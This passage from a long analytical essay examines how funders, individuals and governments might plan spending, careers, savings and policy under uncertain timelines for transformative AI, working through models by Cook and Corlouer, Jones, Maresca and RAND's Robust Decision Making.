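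Even if early work transfers perfectly to a late world, late work is the better choice if it does more than about 1.4 times as much good there as early work does. Ord's example of an organisation that grows for 17 years suggests that a few projects might easily exceed that threshold. Most new organisations don't grow like that, though, so founders should be wary of assuming that theirs will.

### How fast to spend the money

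A funder must decide when to spend as well as what to spend on. Cook and Corlouer built a model in which a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and tries to maximise the chance that AGI (roughly, human-level AI) turns out well. Each year, the funder can spend money on research, spend it on influence over how companies and governments develop AI, or save it. With Cook's central guesses, the money M, research R and influence I change as follows:

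dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x and y are yearly spending on research and influence, r is the growth rate of savings, and c falls over time as more groups compete for influence. The small exponents represent steeply diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more new research. Ignoring the yearly losses, spending $100 million on research in one year would achieve only a fifth as much as spending $10 million a year for ten years, which is a strong reason not to leave all the spending until the end.

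Research and influence together determine how prepared the field is, S. The chance of success if AI arrives at that moment follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(S − S₀)))

The constants k and S₀ depend on the problem's difficulty. Preparation raises the chance of success most when success and failure are about equally likely. An improvement that raises a 50% chance to 73% would raise a 4% chance only to 10%. The model averages Q over the funder's whole timeline, with a 2% yearly discount for other disasters, and searches for the spending plan with the highest average.

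The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much the best plan raises the average chance of success compared with spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
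| Hard | 35% (12%) | 8% (6%) | 5% (2%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was then spending at most 3% a year, less than the model recommended in any of these cases. If the problem is hard and AI is far off, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AI is close, waiting would leave no time to reach it.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a period when the funder knows that AI is about to arrive. Being able to spend 20% of the money in a final year raises the average chance of success by 56%. Surprisingly, the possibility of an alarm is a reason to spend slightly more beforehand.

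The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook gave some of them only five minutes' thought. It leaves out research that other people pay for and any chance that spending delays AI. Under an earlier, simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate is never more than 5% a year, even if AI comes early. Over half of the $32.3 billion that Cook counted as the wider community's money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook had assumed that savings would grow by 20% a year at first. Allowing for the risk of losing them would be a further reason to spend sooner.

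Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder loses by getting the date wrong. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, with a longer one, with a median of 2039. A funder who went from near certainty in the longer timeline to near certainty in the short one, and changed plans accordingly, would raise the chance of success by about 40%. Moving the other way would raise it by about 20%. But moving between 40% and 60% credence in the short timeline made almost no difference, because the best plans for those credences were similar. If the model is roughly right, funders with middling credences don't need a precise forecast to choose a sensible rate of spending, and funders lose most when they are nearly certain of the wrong timeline.

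### Whether to save for an intelligence explosion

MacAskill now thinks that large donors should save most of their money for the period of very fast progress that might follow once AI does the AI research. He and his colleague Tom Davidson argue for this in Forethought's July 2026 podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They suggest that investments could grow 10 to 100 times in value by then, and that donors could hire AI workers instead of struggling to recruit people.

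Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested giving about 5% of a large donor's budget before the end of 2029. Carol N, writing for the grantmaking platform Manifund, would give 30% to 50%. Spread evenly from August 2026, 5% is about 1.5% a year, well below anything in Cook and Corlouer's table, while 30% to 50% is about 9% to 15% a year. (Manifund distributes donations, so it benefits when donors give sooner.)

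Carol N's main objection is that other donors' money will grow as well. Many future donors already own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Someone who gives $1 billion now might provide half of a year's funding. If they wait until it has grown to $10 billion, other donors might be giving $1 trillion a year, so the $10 billion would be only about 1% of the total. If a donor's effect is proportional to their share of funding, giving now does 50 times as much good. Proportionality is too strong an assumption if AI workers create vast numbers of useful things to fund, but Carol N is right that donors shouldn't consider only their own profits.

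The disagreement depends mostly on how quickly money can buy good work. With the diminishing returns in Cook's model, a donor who turned $100 million into $10 billion and spent it all on research in one year would achieve about 20% less than one who spent the original $100 million evenly over ten years. If returns were linear, waiting would do 100 times as much good. MacAskill and Davidson expect AI labour to make returns closer to linear. MacAskill worries, however, that good philanthropy might depend on learning from real projects one after another, which more thinking cannot speed up. Carol N similarly argues for giving now because new organisations need time to earn trust and donors need practice.

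MacAskill also makes an exception for spending that would let donors give more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks such spending will often be the best use of money. Carol N thinks ordinary grants to new organisations already do this, so the two may differ less in practice than their percentages do.

The remaining difference is about what the money is for. Zvi Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers" in a response that a reader quotes below Carol N's post. He argued that by the time of an explosion, humanity will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of money available. That is a good objection if the main aim is to prevent a takeover. But Carol N explains that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so he cares relatively more about improving them. The same distinction led him and Taylor to recommend later dates for some kinds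 of work in their note.

MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. *we need unhobbled donors*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, lists things that individuals can do before the new money arrives. They can fund a new group that a large foundation would find too risky, or give to political candidates, where the number of donors matters because each can give at most $7,000. They could also arrange swaps, in which one donor gives to AI safety now and another promises to support the first donor's favourite cause later. The first donor should consider whether the second will keep the promise if the second donor's AI shares fall.

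### How the field divides its effort now

Ord thinks that the world does too little to prepare for early arrival, but that people already working on AI safety might be doing too much. He hears far more pleas for work on very short timelines than on long ones, and suspects that the field has gone from hedging to betting on an early date. He isn't sure, because nobody can easily see everything the field is doing. Pleas are also poor evidence of where the money and staff go. *ai safety landscape and strategic gaps* argues nearly the opposite, that much current AI safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and that people undervalue non-technical work for short timelines.

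Delaney suggested that somebody should analyse how the field divides its effort between timelines, but the available figures mostly measure its size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the equivalent of 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations doing non-technical work, such as policy, and finds growth of about 30% a year. It doesn't sort them by the arrival date they are preparing for. Sorting them would be difficult, since a programme that trains researchers might produce useful work next year and leaders of the field in 2040.

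The best evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports that it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. One team, which Claire Zabel started in 2025, plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. The other AI teams work on particular subjects and hedge across timelines. The foundation doesn't say how much money each team controls, so outsiders can't calculate how its funding is split between the two approaches.

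Not all of the foundation's reasons for giving faster depend on transformative AI arriving soon. Its head of grantmaking now expects it sooner than before but remains uncertain, and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if it takes much longer. The foundation also wants organisations to grow before new donors arrive, as it does with its health grants.

The grants fit that explanation. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Both organisations could do useful work by the end of 2027, and would still exist if transformative AI did not arrive until 2035. The foundation also took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Moving that fast makes sense if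 transformative AI will arrive soon, but persuading mathematicians to change fields is likely to achieve more if they have time to learn the new one.

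## A person choosing a degree, a career and how much to save

An AI safety group can divide its staff between early and late work, but each staff member has only one career. Suppose Ines, a recent graduate who wants to influence AI policy, can start a junior job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree in public policy. Her choice is adapted from an example in *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's Substack. The degree would make her 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which the rest of her CV would matter more.

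### A degree that pays off from 2029

If Ines plans around a single date, and assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033 and her work will stop mattering then, starting work now and studying first come out equal. Starting now gives her seven useful years. Studying first leaves her five, each worth 1.4 years of work without the extra study, which also comes to seven.

In the post's calculation, the degree is only slightly better when a spread of dates is used instead. On Toby Ord's timeline, counting each year only if transformative AI has not yet arrived, Ines does about 8.2 years' worth of work with the degree and 7.7 without it. Much of that advantage comes from Ord's later median, 2038. With a constant yearly chance of arrival and a median at the end of 2033, she does about 6.3 years' worth either way.

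People will probably make some of the most important decisions about AI after transformative AI arrives, but both calculations treat its arrival as a deadline. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. But he assigns only about 15% of the importance of AI decisions to the years before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On these weights, Ines scores 100 if she starts work now and 103 if she takes the degree (0 before 2029, then 1.4 × 25 + 1.4 × 20 + 40).

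The post then accounts for leverage, meaning how much a year of work achieves in each period. A year of work before 2029 might achieve three times as much as a year between 2029 and 2036, for much the same reasons that AI safety groups give for early work. A year after 2036 might achieve a third as much as a year in that middle period. Multiplying the weights by these figures and scaling them back to 100% reverses the answer.

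| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Adjusted share | Score if Ines starts now | Score with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 44 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 24 | 34 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 19 | 27 |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 100% | – | 100% | 100 | 74 |

The degree costs Ines her work before 2029 and adds 40% to her work over the next eight years. If L is the leverage of work before 2029, she should take the degree when:

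0.4 × (25 + 20) > 15L

This is true when L is below 1.2. The leverage of work after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because the degree makes no difference by then.

| Leverage before 2029 | Good done with the degree, compared with starting now | Boost the degree would need to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11% more | 23% |
| 1 | 4% more | 33% |
| 1.2 | The same | 40% |
| 2 | 14% less | 67% |
| 3 | 26% less | 100% |

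The leverage figure of three is a weak basis for a career decision. It is adapted from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey, and according to the post, the numbers may be completely wrong. Forethought's note disputes that early work has more leverage overall, but it makes an exception for people who already know the field. Ines doesn't know it yet, and a junior analyst may have little influence in 2027, however urgent the problem is.

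The case for the degree is also uncertain. Even if leverage is equal in every period, the degree is the better choice only if less than about 17.5% of the important decisions fall before 2029. Greenblatt's figure was 15%, and the forecasts of November 2026 make a higher one more plausible.

A one-year degree would avoid much of the problem. If the early decisions fall evenly across 2027 and 2028, the degree would be worth taking even at a leverage of three, provided it made Ines at least a third more effective. The post's author is on leave from a master's degree and probably won't return, but doesn't advise everyone against doing one.

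### When slow investment wins

A first-year student on the Effective Altruism Forum used similar reasoning and came out strongly in favour of patience. The student compares rushing into technical AI safety research with staying at university to build foundations and perhaps help the field grow. If timelines are short, rushing achieves 5 units of good and patience achieves nothing. If they are medium, rushing achieves 2 and patience achieves 50. With even odds, rushing averages 3.5 units and patience 25. If p is the chance of short timelines, rushing is better when:

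5p + 2(1 − p) > 50(1 − p)

This is true only when p is above 48/53, or about 91%.

The disagreement comes from how much more effective patience makes each person, not from leverage. The student assumes that rushed work does 2.5 times as much good on short timelines as on medium ones, which is close to the factor of three in Ines's example. In both cases, time spent studying achieves nothing if the crucial period comes first. But patience makes Ines only 1.4 times as effective afterwards, compared with 25 times for the student. If patience also made the student 1.4 times as effective, achieving 2.8 units on medium timelines, the threshold would drop from 91% to 14%.

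Someone who starts a successful organisation could achieve 25 times as much as they would by rushing, but most people who try will not succeed. If one attempt in 20 achieves 50 units and the rest achieve 2, the same as rushing, then patience averages 4.4 units and the threshold is 32%. A person with a middling credence could therefore reasonably choose either. The student admits making up the numbers, and anyone who borrows the method should spend most of their effort estimating the 50-unit payoff.

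### One career in a field of many

Ines has good reason to commit to one path. Half a medical degree doesn't qualify anyone to practise medicine, and one more junior analyst barely adds to the world's policy work, so the returns to her effort are close to linear.

Someone responsible for many careers faces a different problem. Suppose a foundation supports 100 graduates like Ines, who do all the junior policy work in the field, and early work has no extra leverage. According to the second table, a single graduate joining a large field should take the degree. But if all 100 took it, nobody would do the work before 2029. With logarithmic returns, the foundation should put about 88 to work immediately and send the other 12 to university.

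The graduates can therefore be right to make opposite choices even if they agree on how likely AI is to transform the world soon. Delaney, who also wants individuals to specialise, tentatively suggests that AI safety work as a whole should aim at the date by which there is about a 30% chance that transformative AI has arrived. On Ord's numbers, that is around 2033.

### Choosing a trade or profession

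Most people choosing a career don't want to work on AI and mainly want to know which jobs will still pay. Forecasts of which occupations AI will affect differ considerably. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compared six of these forecasts with a new one based on records of how people used Claude and ChatGPT in 2025. It then averaged five of the seven so that no single set of assumptions would determine the result. Better-paid jobs were usually more exposed to AI, but healthcare practice offered the best combination of high pay and low exposure.

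Exposure to AI doesn't necessarily mean unemployment. An anaesthetist needs equipment to monitor patients, so better equipment makes the anaesthetist more useful. A chatbot, however, can replace a copywriter. Early evidence on junior jobs is mixed. Steele and Cruz cite one study that found employment falling by up to 13% among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, and another that attributes the decline mostly to remote work. In a third, companies that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. Steele and Cruz doubt that spending about $33 a month per employee could have caused so much growth.

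These scores describe what chatbots could do or were doing by 2025, so they are a better guide to the next few years than to a world with transformative AI. Nurses, who score low, are somewhat protected if software improves faster than robots, but much less so if both improve quickly.

The length of training also matters. Suppose Karin, aged 20, expects to work until 65 and sees a 5% chance each year that transformative AI will end the extra pay that comes with any qualification. She would get an average of 15 years of extra pay from a three-year course and 10 from a ten-year course. If we ignore what she earns or spends while training, the longer course has to add about 1.5 times as much to her yearly pay to match the shorter one, compared with 1.2 times without AI. Medicine may still add enough, even though the training takes a decade.

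*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a planner who sees that AI makes a skill easier to teach but fails to notice that it will also make the skill less valuable at work. The planner then trains too many people in it. A student who finds programming much easier to learn with an AI tutor could make the same mistake.

### Should anyone still save for retirement?

In January 2026, Elon Musk applied the all-or-nothing claim to retirement saving, telling a podcast audience not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). In the fuller quotation in HousingWire, he made this advice depend on at least some of the podcast's predictions coming true. A listener who gives those predictions a 30% chance still has to plan for the 70% chance that they don't come true.

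The economist Allison Schrager replied that month in a column, *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (2026). She is optimistic about AI and owns an index fund. But in the version of the column on Advisor Perspectives (2026), she also considers a future in which AI adds little to productivity, the stock market falls for years, and the government struggles to pay for benefits, so people need their savings more than ever.

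A small model shows how much these possibilities should change a person's saving. Jamal earns $60,000 and would normally save 15% of it. Suppose he values each doubling of his spending equally, now and in retirement, and chooses the share s that maximises:

ln(1 − s) + k × ln(s)

Here k is how much retirement matters to him compared with the present. The best share to save is k / (1 + k), so his usual 15% implies that k is 3/17. He should multiply k by the chance that he will need his savings. If AI ends his wages decades early but money still matters, his savings will have to last about twice as long, so he should count the chance of that outcome twice.

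| Ordinary future | Savings useless | Wages gone, savings still useful | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 11% |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 70% | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% | 5% |
| 30% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 23% |

Jamal should stop saving only if he is certain that money won't matter. If he thinks AI is as likely to end his wages as to make his savings useless, he should save as usual, however likely he thinks transformative AI is.

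Wages could fall below subsistence even in a rich world. Epoch AI argues that this might happen after AI matches human abilities, because each extra worker adds less when machines, land and other resources are scarce. If labour receives 65% of output and AI multiplies the number of workers by ten while everything else stays the same, wages fall by 55%. More capital and better technology would push wages back up, and Epoch AI doesn't consider its argument conclusive.

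### What economists' saving models add

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) shows that how much to save depends strongly on who will own the AI. In the model, all households start with the same wealth and beliefs. When transformative AI arrives, it takes over every job, and productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. Each household then receives AI workers in proportion to its wealth raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI workers, and if λ is 2, it gets 21% more.

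With λ at 1, households start by saving around 80% of everything the economy produces. With λ at 0, every household gets the same number of AI workers however rich it is. Saving is then lower, and is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, because people expect to be much richer later. When households do compete for AI workers by saving, none gets ahead, because they all save equally.

Maresca calls the saving rates extreme, and no family should treat the 80% rate as advice. The more useful result is that the same belief about when AI will arrive can justify saving far more or far less. Jamal's decision should depend partly on whether he expects governments to share the gains from AI.

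AI shares could partly replace lost wages. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models an economy in which ordinary households can buy shares in listed AI companies, while a separate group owns private AI capital. A sudden leap in AI raises the listed companies' dividends but cuts households' share of total spending, mainly because households cannot sell or insure their future wages. If Jamal lost 20 years of wages, worth $1.2 million, and AI shares rose fivefold, he would need to have owned $300,000 of them before the rise to cover the loss.

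Planning for a slow decline in wages is easier. ngrislain (2026) describes *How to Die Optimally*, an irreverent paper he wrote with two economist friends, largely using AI models, about a worker whose pay AI gradually erodes. In the paper, the worker can survive indefinitely if savings earn more than a critical rate of return. Otherwise, the worker survives much longer by planning ahead than by spending each pay cheque.

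In a simple version, Jamal's $60,000 wage falls by 10% a year and he needs at least $20,000 a year to live on. If he spends everything he earns, he falls below that level in about 11 years. If he cuts his spending to $20,000 immediately and earns 4% a year after inflation on the rest, his money lasts nearly 50 years. At 5% or more, it never runs out. He probably wouldn't want to live that frugally from the start, but even a moderate cut in spending would keep him above $20,000 for many more years.

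### Debt, pensions and steps that are hard to undo

Mowshowitz recalls that nuclear strategists at RAND did not pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he thinks it very likely that AI will destroy everything of value if people build it soon, yet he tells readers to keep saving nearly as much as they otherwise would. His main reasons are that an ordinary future may still happen and that savings could be valuable in some of the stranger ones.

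He also advises against large debts other than a mortgage. Suppose Jamal borrows $20,000 at 8% for a long holiday and has to repay everything after seven years. He will owe about $34,300. If there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will have made the debt irrelevant, he repays $24,000 on average, which is still more than he borrowed. He would break even if that chance were 42%, but he might still lose his job to AI and have to repay the loan. A fixed-rate mortgage is safer because he also gets a house, though it may tie him to a place with few jobs.

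Pension saving is easier to reverse than it looks. Mowshowitz notes that emptying an American retirement account early costs a 10% penalty plus the tax due. If Jamal's employer matches his contributions dollar for dollar, each dollar he puts in becomes two, and he could take out $1.80 after the penalty but before tax. So he should take the match even if he expects to need the money within a few years, as long as the employer's share is his to keep by then.

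Other precautions that require little sacrifice include keeping a larger emergency fund, which would help in an ordinary recession, and learning to use AI at work, which would help in an ordinary career. Leaving a degree a year before the end, or cashing in a pension to spend it, should require much stronger evidence, because the person would be without that degree or pension if AI did not soon transform the world.

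### Having children

Mowshowitz advises people who wonder whether to have children to have them, because he thinks a child's life is worth living even if the world later ends. Someone who thinks the future is likely to be terrible, rather than short, may reasonably disagree, and estimates of when AI will transform the world don't settle that question.

Putting off having a child can be an irreversible choice too. Some people argue that there is less hurry than there used to be, because AI will greatly improve fertility medicine in the 2030s. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of having a child if she tries now and a 40% chance if she waits eight years, unless AI has restored the chance to 80% by then. If she thinks that is 30% likely, waiting leaves her with a 52% chance. She may have other good reasons to wait, but the prospect of better medicine recovers only 12 of the 40 percentage points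 she would otherwise lose.

Parents have to decide which future to raise a child for. In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, a mother expects the usual path from school to university to a career to change a lot during her children's lifetimes, but she also wants them to be ready for a fairly normal future. She points out that in 1750 it would have been too early to stop teaching children blacksmithing or shoemaking, because factories took so long to replace those trades.

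In *Personal AI Planning*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) says AI could bring serious changes within two to five years. He takes this into account in his work on detecting new pathogens, where AI could help attackers but also speed up parts of the defence. At home, he still saves for retirement, books dance gigs a year or more ahead and raises his children largely for the world of the recent past. He admits that this makes no sense from one angle, but his work could affect how the next few years go, while neglecting his pension or his children's schooling wouldn't prepare the family for AI.

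## Governments deciding how much to prepare, and for what

A government spends money for millions of people who disagree about whether transformative AI is coming at all, so it can't plan around one agreed view as a family might. It can estimate how likely a disaster is and how much people would pay to avoid it, or it can look for policies that do tolerably well whatever the probabilities are.

### What it is worth paying to avoid a 1% risk

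American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same figure to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, it could be worth paying 5% to 10% of GDP every year to remove it.

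There is a precedent for large economic sacrifices in response to a risk of death. During the COVID pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones, an economist at Stanford, doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Using an earlier model, he and two colleagues estimated the value of avoiding the pandemic at 28% of GDP.

Money may not remove the whole risk from AI, however, so Jones built a model that allows for this. People give up a share s of their income each year for a decade or so, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. At the best level of spending:

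s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, measured in years of consumption, is about 180 for an average American. With deliberately low guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the product of the three is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

Jones then makes effectiveness depend on how much people have already spent. In his main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Half of it will remain whatever anyone spends, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. After ten years of spending a share s, the risk that remains is:

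0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

The best share is 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, that is roughly $4.6 trillion a year. The share is much higher than 1.8% because spending reduces risk far more in the full model. At the best level of spending, 1% more money lowers the risk by 0.275%, compared with 0.01% in the rough calculation.

| Change to the main case | Best share of GDP per year |
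|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also give some weight to future generations | 29.5% |

All but the last of these figures count only people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should justify such spending on this basis. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future would justify extreme sacrifices now, which a democracy can't impose.

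### When the best amount is zero

Jones also works out when a government should spend nothing. Let ξ be the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T the number of years before the danger comes, and W the number of years' GDP that people would pay to get rid of the removable risk altogether. The best amount is zero when:

ξ × T × W < 1

In the main case, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so the left-hand side is 3 and the first dollar buys about $3 worth of safety. If spending were a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the first dollar would buy 60 cents' worth and people should keep it. They should also keep it if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

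Since nobody knows the true values of the model's inputs, Jones solved it for 10 million random combinations of them. For example, the risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed ranged from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the combinations, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between those levels in the remaining 1.8%.

A government doesn't know which combination is true, so it has to choose a single amount to spend for all of them. By Jones's equations, that amount is about 12% of GDP if the danger is ten years away, even though there is a one in three chance that the money is wasted.

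Jones's figure for the risk combines the chance that transformative AI arrives within the period with the chance that it kills everyone if it does. People usually dispute these two probabilities separately. The table below applies his equations to different estimates of how likely transformative AI is to arrive within ten years, assuming a 5% chance of extinction if it arrives.

| Credence in arrival | Overall risk | Best share if a year's GDP removes 50% of the removable risk | If it removes 20% | If it removes 5% |
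|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 20% | 16% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 29% | 33% | 4% |

If one minister thought there was a 30% chance that AI would soon transform the world and another thought 50%, they would want fairly similar budgets as long as they agreed about what the money could do. But if one thought spending a year's GDP would remove 20% of the removable risk and the other thought 5%, they would disagree about whether to spend anything. So they should probably argue less about timelines and more about how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

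Jones's model is weakest on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. In the main case, spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes about 7% of the removable risk and spending 2% removes about 13%, so the second 1% does almost as much good as the first. Taylor and MacAskill thought that even tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well on AI safety quickly. If they are right, returns diminish much faster than Jones assumes, and a government could be fairly confident about spending the first few billion dollars but not know how to spend $4.6 trillion.

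*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly large figure with a different model. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk completely, even if that risk is only about 1%. This is an estimate of how much safety is worth, and a finance minister would still need to know whether any available spending could achieve it.

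Smaller countries also face the problem that most of the benefit of their spending goes to foreigners. Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. If Jones's main case describes the United States, the first dollar Britain spent alone would buy its own citizens less than 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount would be zero. The case for large budgets is therefore mainly a case for countries to share the cost. A small country acting alone needs measures that are cheaper or that specifically protect its own people.

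### Planning without agreed probabilities

Jones's method needs at least a rough probability for everything that matters. Officials often face deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or on how the system works. RAND developed a method for such cases around the year 2000, called Robust Decision Making. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

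1. Decision-makers set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions.
3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. Decision-makers look for changes that would prevent those failures, and weigh the benefit of each change against its cost or difficulty.

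They repeat the cycle until they have a plan they can accept. They start with a plan and ask what would have to happen for it to fail, whereas planners usually predict the future first and then choose a plan for it.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, used the method to revise its long-term plan. The 2005 plan relied on increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not account for climate change. In 2007, RAND tested the plan in 200 futures that differed in climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency met its own targets. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, which the agency defined as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20% above the original estimate.

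Most of the failures occurred when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, at least 3% less of the rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut imports more than expected. Otherwise the plan coped reasonably well, so the agency knew which conditions to watch for.

RAND then found that if the agency kept the same plan but compared supply with demand every five years, and acted when the gap grew too large, the number of failures fell to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of water from wet years brought it down to 25, and the agency chose this version. It could have removed nearly all the remaining failures by adopting every improvement at once, but that would have been much harder to carry out. According to Lempert and colleagues, even residents who doubted climate change supported the result. They only had to agree that the agency should act if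 the climate became drier.

Most of the improvement came from regular reviews, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to prepare for AI in stages. But the agency had two advantages that a government planning for AI lacks. It had a decent model of how rain becomes tap water, whereas nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects a society. It could also wait five years between reviews because water shortages develop slowly, while the AI Futures Project's forecasts changed substantially in under three months.

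The method can still expose an assumption that a conclusion depends on too heavily. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that whether it did depended mainly on two of them, the chance of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. Under almost any other assumption, the guarantee saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it. The only evidence here of how much the analysis contributed to that decision is RAND's own account.

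### Regret depends on which futures are on the list

Analysts who use Robust Decision Making often compare policies by regret, which is how far each policy falls short of the best choice for the future that occurs. The city with three plans is an example. Its full programme costs $40 million, its pilot costs $5 million (plus $40 million to complete the programme after a warning), and the city loses $100 million if it is unprepared when AI arrives.

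Suppose the council considers only two futures. If AI doesn't arrive, the best plan is to do nothing, which costs nothing. The pilot's regret is $5 million and the full programme's is $40 million. If AI arrives after a warning, the best plan is the full programme, which costs $40 million. The pilot costs $45 million, so its regret is again $5 million, while doing nothing has a regret of $60 million. A council that wants to minimise its largest possible regret should choose the pilot.

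AI might also arrive without warning. The pilot would then cost $105 million, compared with $40 million for the full programme, a regret of $65 million. Including this possibility moves the pilot from the best of the three plans to the worst.

| Plan | Largest regret with two futures | Largest regret with three futures | Largest average regret over a range of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | $40 million | $40 million | $30 million |
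| Nothing | $60 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Pilot | $5 million | $65 million | $24.5 million |

Because this rule ignores probabilities, the council would switch to the full programme even if everyone thought the chance of AI arriving without warning was one in a million. The people who write the list of futures therefore have much power over the result. A council that can't agree on a probability may find it just as hard to agree on whether a remote possibility belongs on the list.

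The council can do better by using what its members agree on, as the last column does. Suppose their credences in AI's arrival run from 10% to 70%, and their estimates of the chance of a warning run from 25% to 75%. For each combination, the council can work out how much more each plan costs on average than the cheapest one. The full programme does worst at a credence of 10%, when it costs $30 million more than doing nothing. The pilot does worst at a credence of 70% with a 25% chance of warning, when it costs $24.5 million more than the full programme. This is the smallest worst-case extra cost of the three plans, and it remains so unless someone puts the chance of a warning below about 12%. Middling credences, though vague, are enough to rule out some plans.

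### Is it enough for a policy to be good enough?

Many people who use Robust Decision Making recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that gives acceptable results across the widest range of futures, even if it is the best policy in none of them. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) see the appeal of this advice, because a policy that is ideal on a minister's best guess might be catastrophic on other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out.

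They don't think the method's record can settle the matter, though, so the case for robust satisficing has to rest on argument. The method is young, and many of the decisions it has informed will take decades to play out. The water agency's 25 failures, for instance, occurred in computer simulations.

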